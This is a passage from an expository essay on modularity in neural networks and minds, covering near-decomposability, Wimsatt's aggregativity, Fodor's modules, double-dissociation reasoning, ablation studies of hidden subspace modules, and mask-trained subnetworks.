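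Large weights can also have no effect. If two units always have the same activation and send it to a third unit with weights of 5 and −5, their contributions cancel. A small weight can change the network's answer when two answers are nearly tied. In Simon's building, a weak interaction needs a long time to have a large effect. Most neural networks pass information through each layer once instead of settling gradually as the building's temperatures do, so a weak interaction may change the result in a single pass.

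Finally, *Q* is calculated with units as the parts. A layer with one unit for *a* + *b* and another for *a* − *b* therefore looks thoroughly mixed, even if the next layer recovers *a* and *b* and processes them separately. Even when the groups are real, *Q* doesn't measure what any of them does, which is a question about functional modules.

### When is a whole just the sum of its parts?

A system's parts can interact strongly and still explain what it does. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, shows why by setting out what it would take for a property of a whole to be a mere sum of the properties of its parts. He calls such a property aggregative, and gives four conditions:

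1. The property stays the same if we rearrange the parts or exchange them for equivalent ones.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
3. The property stays the same if we divide the system into subsystems and put them back together.
4. The parts don't help or hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass meets all four conditions, but very few other properties do. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less space once the salt has dissolved.

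Wimsatt's main example is a chain of amplifiers. If three amplifiers multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the chain multiplies it by 30 in whatever order we connect them. (He counts this as aggregative although the numbers multiply, because loudness in decibels adds up.) But the order can matter if the amplifiers aren't connected in a chain. Suppose the first two amplifiers receive the same signal, and the third amplifies the sum of their outputs. The total is then (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. Swapping the 2 and the 3 makes no difference, but swapping the 2 and the 5 gives (5 + 3) × 2 = 16.

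Real amplifiers also have limits, so their order can matter even in a chain. Suppose the amplifier that doubles its input can't produce more than 10 volts. If it comes before one that multiplies by 10, an input of 3 volts becomes 6 and then 60. In the opposite order, the input becomes 30 and then only 10. Wimsatt argues that properties often seem aggregative only because we have idealised the parts or held their arrangement fixed without noticing.

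The four-unit system has properties of both kinds. Its average is 15 whether the starting values are paired as 30 with 10 and 14 with 6, or as 30 with 14 and 10 with 6. But the second arrangement takes longer to even out, because the averages of its pairs start 14 apart instead of 10. This time is therefore not aggregative, yet we can derive it exactly from the couplings and the starting values.

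To explain a system by its organised parts, we only need to derive its behaviour from the properties of the parts and how they are organised. Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and he argues that we can still explain it by the parts and their interactions. For example, a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source in the right way will make an electrical current oscillate. None of them oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate the frequency from the properties of the components and how they are connected.

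The circuit is what the biologist Richard Levins called a composed system. Each part affects the signals that pass through it but not how the other parts respond to signals, so we can learn what each part does by studying it alone. Levins thought evolved systems can be harder to understand, because their parts have developed together and it may not be clear what the parts are. A trained network resembles an evolved system in this respect, since its weights have adapted to one another.

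Wimsatt also warns that researchers tend to try different ways of dividing a system until its properties look as aggregative as possible, and then regard that division as the natural one. Such a division can be very useful, but researchers may forget the special conditions under which it works.

### Do some cognitive systems resist decomposition?

Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither. They conclude that mechanists must either stretch their account to cover these explanations or accept them as counterexamples to the claim, made by several mechanists, that biology has no workable alternative to mechanistic explanation.

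Their sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, emphasises context and global constraints. We can't assign a brain region one fixed operation if what it does depends on what the rest of the brain is doing. And if a property of the whole brain limits what its regions can do, studying the regions one at a time may miss the cause of their behaviour.

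Many of the explanations in dispute use graph theory, the mathematics of connected points. Neuroscientists have found, for instance, that the brain has a small-world organisation, in which most connections are local but a few steps link any two regions. Some regions are hubs with unusually many connections. These are facts about the whole network, not any one region.

Bechtel responds in *Network Organization in Health and Disease* (2013) that such facts belong in a mechanistic explanation. In his view, traditional mechanistic science identified parts and their operations, and graph theory now helps scientists understand how large numbers of parts are organised. The graph's points are still brain regions or cells, and its connections still show which of them can affect which others.

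Mechanists can also deny that decomposition and localisation define their kind of explanation. Zednik (2011) describes them as heuristics that often help scientists discover a mechanism. If a heuristic fails, the mechanism may be hard to find but could still exist.

The four-unit system supports the mechanists here. When *e* = 1, it has no pairs we could study separately, but the four units and their couplings still explain everything it does. We only lose the simpler explanation with two parts. This hardly matters for a system with four units, but for a brain or a large neural network, an explanation that includes every unit would be useless to us. Near-decomposability therefore matters less for whether a compositional explanation exists than for whether people can find and use one.

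Silberstein and Chemero could reply that this is the stretching they had in mind. If any set of interacting things counts as a mechanism, the claim that all explanations are mechanistic has little content. For the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, the choice of framework depends more on how the brain is organized. He thinks explanation by components suits a brain that is at least nearly decomposable. But he believes the brain is a huge network of overlapping hierarchies that affect one another in every direction, and for such a brain we may want something more flexible.

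### Does training produce modules?

Whether trained networks are structurally modular seems to depend on how researchers train them. Much of the early work used simulated evolution, in which a program repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that perform best.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals change but keep the same subgoals. Their networks received an image, four pixels wide and two high, which could contain certain patterns on the left and on the right. Networks that always had to detect whether there was a pattern on both sides did not become modular. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs, so only the final part had to change when the goal did.

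However, a later attempt to reproduce this experiment with a simpler selection procedure yielded only non-modular networks. One possible reason is that switching repeatedly between the same two goals can also favour a non-modular network that is good at that switch.

In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested another explanation, that modules evolve because connections use up resources. They used a very similar image task with a fixed goal, but penalised networks for having more connections. The penalty was enough to produce separate modules for the left and right sides of the image. These networks also adapted faster than non-modular ones when the goal changed, so modularity may first evolve because it reduces the number of connections and only later help networks adapt.

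In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues measured how well they could divide ordinarily trained networks into groups of neurons with strong internal connections and weak external ones. Trained networks were usually easier to divide than networks with random starting weights. They were often also easier to divide than networks with the same weights in a shuffled order, so the arrangement of the weights mattered and not just their sizes. But a network can be more modular than a random one without having parts that we could study separately.

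### Modules from noise

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) found that certain kinds of noise can make a network modular. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 32 units each. A network received four numbers and had to produce four outputs, each a different curved function of just one input. The ideal solution therefore has four separate channels. But a network can also solve the task by mixing the inputs in its early layers and separating them later, and far more solutions are of this kind.

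During training, the researchers added random noise to each unit's activation *h*. The variance of the noise (its typical squared size) was 0.01 × |*h*|ᵅ. With α = 0, the noise is additive, so it is equally large for every activation. With α = 1, the variance is proportional to the size of the activation, as in a Poisson process and, roughly, in some real neurons. With α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, so doubling the activation doubles the typical size of the noise.

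To detect modules, Qian and colleagues compared the incoming weights of the units in each layer and calculated a set of numbers similar to the decay rates in the four-unit example. When *e* = 0.01, the four rates in that example are 0 for the overall average, 0.04 for the difference between the pairs, and 2.02 for the difference inside each of the two pairs. The example has two groups and two rates close to zero, so a network with four modules should have four values near zero and then a large jump. The researchers found this pattern with Poisson and multiplicative noise, but not with additive noise or no noise.

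The type of noise affects how much error a noisy unit causes. If the unit has activation *h* and outgoing weight *w*, the noise adds an average of 0.01 × *w*² × |*h*|ᵅ to the squared error of the unit that receives its output. For a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4, this is 0.0025 with additive noise (α = 0), 0.01 with Poisson noise (α = 1) and 0.04 with multiplicative noise (α = 2). Additive noise therefore penalises only large weights, and a network can mix its inputs without making its weights larger. Poisson and multiplicative noise also penalise large activations.

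Mixing can make activations larger if a unit has to stay positive to pass on its information without distortion. Suppose *a* and *b* each range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries only *a* then needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activation from falling below zero. A unit that carries (*a* + *b*)/√2 or (*a* − *b*)/√2 needs a baseline of √2, because its signal can fall to −√2. When *a* and *b* are both zero, the squared activations of two separate units add up to 2, while those of the two mixed units add up to 4. The squared outgoing weights add up to the same total in both cases, so under multiplicative noise the mixed units cause twice as much error. This would fit another of the researchers' findings, that multiplicative noise didn't produce modules in a linear network without baselines, where units can be negative without distorting the signal.

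Qian and colleagues got the same effect without the noise by adding a penalty to the training objective, equal to the sum of every squared weight times the squared activation it transmits. Dropout, a common training method that randomly switches units off, also produced modules, and its effect on a unit also grows with the unit's activation. A standard penalty on squared weights alone did not produce modules.

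The modules followed the structure of the task. When the researchers changed the task so that two of the inputs had to be mixed before the functions were applied, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate channels after that. When the outputs had to be mixed instead, it kept the channels separate until its last layer.

But the networks needed a lot of data to find this structure. The researchers estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as *D* × *m*ᴰ, where *D* is the number of separate functions and *m* is the number of examples needed to learn one. If one function takes 10 examples, four functions take about 40,000 and six take about 6 million. A learner that already knew which input belonged to which output would need about 10. The tasks were also designed to be perfectly separable, so the results don't show whether the same penalty would divide a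 language model into modules.

### Does modular wiring lead to compositional generalisation?

Qian and colleagues also tested whether modular networks handle new combinations better. For this test they built the modules in from the start, instead of using networks that had become modular through noise, and trained the networks with only the standard penalty on weights. The results therefore show what modular wiring can do once a network has it.

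In one task, the network received two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and had to calculate exp(−2(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)), a bell-shaped function that peaks when both numbers are zero. It can do this by squaring each number, adding the squares, and applying one more function to the sum. The training pairs all had matching signs, and the test pairs had opposite signs.

A network with a separate module for each number usually did almost as well on the test as on the training examples, and its modules had learned to square their inputs. A fully connected network did much worse on the test, as did a network with the same later layers as the modular one but a fully connected first layer. The modular network could reuse what it had learned about each number because each module received only one of the two numbers.

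Even so, in two or three out of every 20 runs, the modular network found a different solution that fitted the training examples but failed the test. In the simplest version, each module squares its number but keeps the sign, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and −0.5 becomes −0.25. The last part of the network then ignores the sign of the total. This works whenever both numbers have the same sign. But for 0.5 and −0.5 the total is 0 instead of 0.5, so the network outputs 1 instead of about 0.37. Both solutions have the same two modules and the same pattern of connections, so we can tell them apart only by testing the network on new combinations or by finding out what each module computes.

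## Functional modules and the evidence from damage

Researchers can find out what a module does by ablating it and seeing which abilities suffer. A system has functional modules if disabling each of its parts impairs one function and spares another. Neuropsychologists have long looked for such modules by studying people with brain injuries, and experiments on artificial networks have shown where inferences from damage to modules can go wrong.

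### Fodor's modules and weaker ones

Most discussions of mental modules start from Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor had in mind systems such as those that recognise faces or work out the grammar of a sentence we hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the nine features that he thought such systems tend to have:

1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow subject, such as faces.
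2. Mandatory operation: it runs automatically, so you can't choose to hear your own language as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: you aren't aware of its intermediate steps.
4. Fast processing: it takes half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers simple classifications such as "dog", and not theoretical ones such as "proton".
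7. Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
8. Characteristic breakdown: damage impairs it in specific ways, as when someone loses only the ability to recognise faces.
9. Characteristic development: it matures at much the same pace and in the same order in all normal children.

A system is modular in Fodor's sense if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree. The most important is encapsulation, which he considered more or less essential. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after you have measured them, so your visual system apparently can't use the measurement. Encapsulation also helps explain why modules are fast, since they have less information to search.

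Even perception may not fit this description well. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, which suggests that vision uses information from hearing. The brain region that researchers once considered dedicated to faces also responds to cars and birds.

Later theorists proposed weaker definitions. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, requires only that modules can be damaged separately and that other systems can't access their internal workings. They don't have to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense, deal with a narrow subject or have separate circuitry. Evolutionary psychologists, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, count any cognitive system that natural selection favoured for a particular function as a module. Neuropsychologists, as Davies describes their practice in *Double Dissociation* (2010), make the even weaker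 assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components.

Ablation can test for modules in this last sense, but it is weak evidence for modules of Fodor's kind. A part of a network might receive information from every other part and still be necessary for only one task. Removing that part would impair only that task, even though the part is not encapsulated.

### Composition without modules, and modules without composition

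Fodor believed in both modules and compositional thought, but he assigned them to different parts of the mind. He argued that the central systems we use to reason and decide what to believe are not modular. Anything we know may be relevant to a belief, so a fact about botany could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. We also judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else we believe. An encapsulated system could not reason in these ways, because it can't consult the rest of what we know.

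Yet by the argument from systematicity, the thoughts we reason with must have constituents. The thought that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat has parts you can rearrange, and your evidence for it may come from paw prints, a phone call or what you know about cats. Fodor therefore held that central thought is compositional but not modular. He was pessimistic about explaining it, because he thought that science succeeds with subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do within the whole system. This condition is close to Simon's near-decomposability, and central systems don't meet it.

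Suppose the adder that begins with *a* + *b* uses one circuit for both additions. We can still explain its answers as the result of two steps, but damage to the circuit will affect both steps, so they don't belong to separate modules.

A thermometer and a clock in one housing illustrate the reverse case. You can break either one without affecting the other, but nothing in the device combines temperatures with times. A mind made entirely of specialised modules would have a similar difficulty, which Carruthers calls the Domain Integration Problem. If one module deals only with colours and another only with positions, neither can represent that the key is to the left of the blue door. Something that isn't limited to one subject has to combine the two, and Carruthers suggests that language does this. Showing that a network has separate parts for colour and position would not show that it can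 combine them, or how.

### The inference from double dissociation

Suppose a brain injury leaves someone unable to recognise faces but still able to read. The two abilities may use separate machinery, or they may share machinery and recognising faces may be harder, so that a moderate injury affects it first. Davies describes an example of the second possibility from Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Destroying more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but destroying as much as half left its ability to run a simpler maze intact.

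In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern, who can recognise faces but not read. Together the two patients form a double dissociation. If faces were simply harder than words, the second patient should have trouble with faces too.

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) discusses a well-known example from reading aloud. One patient, KT, could read all the regular and invented words in a test, but only 47 per cent of irregular words, such as "pint". Another patient, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. A natural explanation is that one module stores the pronunciations of known words and another applies general rules, and that KT's injury damaged the first and WB's the second.

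A double dissociation can occur without two separate modules. Suppose spelling and counting depend on one shared resource. Spelling gets worse in proportion to the damage, while counting survives mild damage and then collapses. Ann has 70 per cent of the resource left and scores 70 in spelling and 95 in counting. Ben has 30 per cent left and scores 30 in spelling and 5 in counting. Ann counts better than she spells and Ben spells better than he counts, but their patterns differ only because Ben has more damage. Neuropsychologists call such a pattern a resource artefact.

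We can rule this out if Ann counts better than Ben *and* Ben spells better than Ann. If more of the resource never makes anyone worse, whoever had more of it would do at least as well as the other on both tasks. KT and WB pass this stricter test, since KT did better with invented words and WB did better with real ones.

Davies argues that the step from such a pattern to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction. It relies on background assumptions, including that all normal people have the same cognitive components, and that an injury can remove components but not add new ones or massively reorganise the others. These two assumptions are safer for artificial networks, because researchers can make identical copies of a network, and its weights stay fixed after an ablation unless someone trains it further. But we still have to decide which explanation is best,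 and research on artificial networks has produced several that don't involve the expected modules.

### Dissociations without the expected modules

Some people with deep dyslexia, a disorder in which a person may read "forest" as "tree", read concrete words much better than abstract ones. One patient read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract words. Another read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract words. By the usual reasoning, the brain should have a module for each kind of word.

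Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found the same kind of double dissociation in a network that had no such modules. The network came from Plaut and Shallice (1993), *Deep dyslexia*, and learned to read 40 words by mapping their letters to meanings and those meanings to sounds. It represented each meaning by switching on some of 98 semantic features. Clean-up units then adjusted these features to turn an approximate meaning into that of a known word.

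Damage to the connections leading from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections leading to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words had more features in this network. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that these extra features let concrete words make better use of the clean-up process and depend less than abstract words on the direct connections from the letters. Every word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees.

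Bullinaria thinks that Plaut's result is a problem only for some definitions of "module", since the two damaged places did have different roles. This seems right, but the roles were not the ones the patients' symptoms suggest. The double dissociation correctly indicated that two parts of the network contributed differently to concrete and abstract words, but it would be wrong to conclude that one part was for concrete words and the other for abstract words.

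Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), shows that two functions can doubly dissociate even when they share almost all their machinery. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but we don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Two tasks can even dissociate when they use exactly the same parts, if people can work around the loss of a part in one task but not in the other. For example, healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone who injures their right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write on the blackboard, while someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit.

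In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated an old microprocessor running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors turned out to be necessary for one game but not the others. These transistors take part in simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games differ in which of these operations they require. An experimenter who knew nothing about the chip might mistake the transistors for specialists in that one game.

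### Small networks and lucky lesions

Other double dissociations arise because a network is too small. Bullinaria and Chater showed in 1995 that damage to small networks can produce convincing dissociations in arbitrary directions. Suppose the inputs to an output unit add up to 5. If two units contribute 12 and −7, removing the first changes the total to −7 and probably reverses the answer, so each unit behaves like a module. If 100 units contribute about 0.05 each, removing any one of them hardly changes the total.

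Their networks learned regular items, which all followed one rule, and irregular items, which followed none. When they made the networks larger and more distributed, the double dissociations faded, leaving only single dissociations in which the regular items survived damage better. Regular items survive better because their weight changes reinforce one another during training, so the network learns them more thoroughly and loses them only after more damage. Bullinaria warns that avoiding misleading effects may take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

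Bullinaria himself later found an exception to this result. A network also learns items better if it encounters them more often. He trained a fully distributed network on irregular items that appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, so that the advantages of frequency and regularity roughly balanced. Removing units and removing connections disturbed this balance at different rates. With the right amount of each, he could produce a double dissociation that passed the stricter test. He considers this rather contrived, but points out that irregular words in real languages tend to be common.

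The choice of cases can also create a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network were the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose random damage affects two tasks equally on average, but the difference between their scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. About one damaged network in 44 will do at least 20 points better on the first task, and just as many will do at least 20 points better on the second. If researchers publish only these extreme cases, they will appear to have found a double dissociation.

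This is a serious worry with patients, whom researchers often study one at a time because they are unusual. It is much less serious with artificial networks, because we can repeat an ablation on thousands of inputs and compare it with many random ablations of the same size. More data doesn't solve the problem that Plaut and Chater raised, because a double dissociation, however reliable, shows only that two tasks don't depend on all the same parts in the same way. To say what the parts do, we have to compare particular models of the system.

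Chater adds that even a single dissociation can be valuable when we do this. WB could read real words but not invented ones. This pattern is hard to reproduce in some neural network models of reading, so it counts against those models even without the evidence from KT.

### Modules hidden by a rotation

Damage can also fail to reveal modules that exist, as in the layer whose units held *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Suppose a network stores its answers to two yes-or-no questions, A and B, in much the same way, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Its two units hold

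*h*₁ = (A + B)/√2 and *h*₂ = (A − B)/√2.

Later parts of the network recover A as (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and B as (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2. If the result is zero, they choose an answer at random. If we silence *h*₁, the network still recovers both A and B correctly from *h*₂ when they differ. When they are the same, *h*₂ is zero and the network chooses both answers at random, so it gets each question right three quarters of the time. Silencing *h*₂ has the same effect, except that the network chooses at random when the answers differ.

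| What we remove | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Unit *h*₁ | 75% | 75% |
| Unit *h*₂ | 75% | 75% |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 50% | 100% |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | 100% | 50% |

Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 means subtracting the average of the two units from each. If A is 1 and B is −1, the units hold 0 and √2. Their average is 1/√2, so subtracting it leaves −1/√2 and 1/√2. The network now recovers 0 for A, so it can only guess A's value, but it still recovers −1 for B. Removing the other direction harms only B. The layer has two perfectly separate modules, but we can see them only if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees.

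Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for hidden modules of this kind. They distinguish three levels of modularity. A network is modular at the unit level if separate functions use separate units. It has orthogonal modularity if the functions become separate after a rotation, as in the table. Linear modularity also allows stretching and slanting the axes, so the directions for A and B need not be at right angles.

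To see what the linear level adds, suppose a network stores A along the direction (1, 0) and B along (0.6, 0.8). Its first unit then holds A + 0.6B and its second holds 0.8B. If A is 1 and B is −2, these values are −0.2 and −1.6. Silencing the second unit, which holds only B, still leaves −0.2 in the first, so the rest of the network will compute as if A were negative. No pair of perpendicular directions avoids such interference completely. But subtracting all of B's contribution, which is −1.2 in the first unit and −1.6 in the second, leaves A's value of 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second.

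The three levels are nested, because reordering the units is a special case of rotating the axes, which is a special case of a linear map. To avoid extreme linear maps, Saha and colleagues limit the ratio of a map's largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. This ratio is 1 for a rotation and 2 for the slanted example. It would be about 10 if the two directions were only 11 degrees apart.

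### An index of double dissociation

Saha and colleagues score each division of a network with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(*s*₁, *s*₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂), 0).

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the drops in accuracy that each ablation causes in the task it targets, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the drops it causes in the other task. The index subtracts the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended one, so it is high only if both ablations are selective. In the yes-or-no example, silencing units gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while removing directions gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. We expect the index to go no higher than 0.5 for yes-or-no questions, because a network that guesses is still right half the time.

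They applied the index to recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks devised by Yang and colleagues in 2019. The Anti task requires the network to point in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and DM1 requires it to point to the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues chose this pair because the tasks don't seem to share any computation.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varies during each task. They found clusters of specialised units in networks that used a function called softplus, whose output is always positive, but no clear clusters in networks that used tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues later found the same. They counted a unit as specialised if its activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74 per cent of the units in the softplus networks were specialised,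 compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks.

To look for modules that cut across units, they trained a map that divided the network's activity into one subspace for each task and a remainder. The map had to let a simple readout get the right answers for each task from that task's subspace alone. They then ran the original network on new trials. At every step they applied the map, set one subspace to zero, reversed the map and let the network continue.

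| Activation function | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, the most specialised units gave no double dissociation, because silencing them did too much damage to the other task. A search for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08, but after a rotation or a linear map the dissociation was clear. An answer counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target. A random direction would therefore be correct one time in five, so we wouldn't expect an index much above 0.8. The softplus networks came close to this limit.

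The softplus networks scored slightly lower with a linear map than with a rotation, although every rotation is also a linear map. Training therefore didn't always find the best map, so small differences between the scores don't mean much.

These networks perform only one of their tasks on any trial. Saha and colleagues also studied a harder case, based on an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, in which a network receives motion and colour inputs at the same time and a signal specifies which to report. In ten tanh networks trained on this task, units and rotations gave an index close to zero regardless of subspace size, but linear maps separated the two functions.

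| What they removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The average index was 0.26. We wouldn't expect more than about 0.37, because guessing would already give 50 per cent, so the index is not as low as it looks next to the other results. The last row shows that the remainder also matters for both tasks, so the two modules are not the whole mechanism.

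Finding a direction that carries information doesn't show that the network needs that direction. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well and another that predicted colour well, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues then looked for similar divisions in image and language models. For images, they tried to separate content, such as the objects in a scene, from style, such as its colours and textures. They repainted each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 images. They trained a map that placed images of the same scene close together in one subspace and images of the same style close together in another.

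In the main text, they tested these subspaces by retrieval and not by ablation. Each of 10,000 new images had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace and counted how many shared its style, then did the same in the content subspace. Dividing the first count by the second gives a style ratio, which is 1 if the two subspaces are equally good at finding matches of style. They calculated a content ratio in the corresponding way. These are the results for Swin-Base, a transformer for images:

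| Kind of map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models gave similar results. The exceptions were the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, where even linear maps gave ratios below 1.3.

For language, Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax from meaning. The meaning subspace had to place a sentence near its paraphrases, and the syntax subspace had to place it near sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. In Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million weights, the syntax subspace was much better at finding a sentence with the same structure. The meaning subspace succeeded about 6 per cent as often after a linear map, and about 67 per cent as often when the units were only reordered. Saha and colleagues attribute these results to GPT-2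 XL in the text, but the table's caption lists Pythia 410M, and a fuller table in the appendix confirms the caption. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, because GPT-2 XL shows the same overall pattern.

It is less certain what counts as syntax here. In one example set from Saha and colleagues, every sentence contains "through", "their" and "when". A subspace might group such sentences by these small words without representing sentence structure. Paraphrases also share words, as the researchers acknowledge, which makes them easier to match.

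The style subspace also predicted responses in early visual areas better than the content subspace did, while the content subspace was better for areas involved in recognising objects. In areas that process language, meaning predicted activity better than syntax did, but the full sentence representation was better than either.

Retrieval and brain activity can't show whether the *model* uses the subspaces separately. A network could represent style in its own subspace and never use that subspace, as with the directions for motion and colour that made no difference. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace from an image model to see whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but not at judging textures. Until someone does this, the evidence for functional modules is much stronger for the recurrent networks than for the image and language models.

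### Could the map create the modules?

A sceptic might object that Saha and colleagues trained their maps to separate two functions and then reported that the functions were separate. With hundreds of dimensions to choose from, a flexible map might find a division in any network. This worry is more pressing because they selected maps partly for producing the effect they wanted to measure. During training, they regularly checked how much each candidate map's ablations impaired the intended tasks and kept the map that scored best, although they calculated the final index on separate trials.

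They ran several controls to answer this objection. For the motion and colour networks, they compared each trained map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in different directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, against 0.26 for the trained maps. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers for motion and colour, and these gave an index of 0.01. Flexibility alone was therefore not enough to produce a double dissociation.

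Shuffling the content and style labels of the images lowered the ratios for Swin-Base to about 1. This shows that the map can't separate arbitrary groups of images. But it doesn't show that training gave the network its separate subspaces, because content and style already differ in the images. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network would help settle whether training produced them. Some of the linear maps for images also had extreme stretching ratios of around 10,000, although the separation didn't depend on these cases.

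Another control used handwritten digits in 100 styles. The researchers tried to use the map to separate the content of an image from the category of digit it shows. This is impossible because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit, so a method that always found modules would wrongly find them here. The map failed to separate content from category, but it did separate content from style.

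The most persuasive control uses tasks that overlap with DM1. In one version of DM1, the network has to remember one stimulus during a delay before comparing it with another, and in a different version it has to ignore some of the stimuli. Saha and colleagues searched for maps that would separate DM1 from each of these tasks, but no linear map they found had an index above 0.06 in either kind of network. The search that separated DM1 from Anti couldn't separate it from tasks that involve the same comparison, as we would expect if the network reuses one mechanism for all of them.

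## Subnetworks for subtasks and the reuse of components

An efficient network would have separate parts for different subtasks and reuse the same part whenever a subtask recurs. The networks that Saha and colleagues studied may reuse a part in this way for comparisons.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, call a network structurally compositional if it solves a task by solving the subtasks in separate parts and combining the results. In its full form, this requires two properties that Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) had already distinguished in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. The network must use different parts for different subtasks (specialisation) and the same part for the same subtask wherever it occurs (reuse).

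The adder that begins with *a* + *b* doesn't reuse components, because it has a separate table for each addition. The second table already contains the sum of any two digits, so the adder could use it for both steps and need 190 entries instead of 290. It would also have less to learn, because with two tables it has to learn entries such as 4 + 7 separately for each.

### How to train a mask

To find the part of a network that performs a subtask, researchers can train a mask, which specifies for each weight whether to keep it or set it to zero. The weights they keep form a subnetwork. Csordás and colleagues do this as follows:

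1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask and collect examples that test it.
3. Give every weight a score *l*, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). At the start, this probability is 0.9 for every weight.
4. Decide at random, using these probabilities, which weights to keep. Set the others to zero and measure the error on the examples.
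5. Adjust the scores to reduce the error, while a penalty pushes all of them down. A weight keeps a high score only if removing it does enough harm.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, then keep the weights whose probability is above one half.

Step 5 is awkward because training relies on small changes, but a weight in a mask is either on or off. Csordás and colleagues measure the error with on-off switches, but adjust the scores as if the switches moved smoothly. Lepori and colleagues start with smooth switches and gradually make them closer to on-off. They multiply each weight by 1/(1 + e^(−*βs*)), where *s* is the weight's score and *β* grows during training. As *β* rises from 1 to 200, the multiplier for a weight with a score of 0.05 rises from 0.51 to 0.99995, while the multiplier for a score of −0.05 falls from 0.49 to 0.00005.

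The final mask has to be on-off because one that could multiply weights by any number might turn the network into a different one.

### Subnetworks that the network does not use

Even an on-off mask can isolate a solution that the network doesn't use. Suppose a single unit adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*, with a weight of 1 on each. If we remove the weight on *c*, the remaining subnetwork computes *a* + *b* perfectly, although the full network never computes that sum as a separate step.

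Larger networks have many more possible masks. Twenty weights have over a million, and BERT-Small, a language model that Lepori and colleagues studied, has about 12.8 million weights to choose from. Earlier researchers had found that masking even a network with random weights can produce a subnetwork that performs well.

Researchers therefore need several controls. They can test whether the subnetwork fails on the other subtasks. They can invert the mask, which ablates the subnetwork, and see whether the rest of the network fails only on the subtask the mask was trained for. They can also train masks on a random network, and train several masks on the same network to see whether they pick the same weights.

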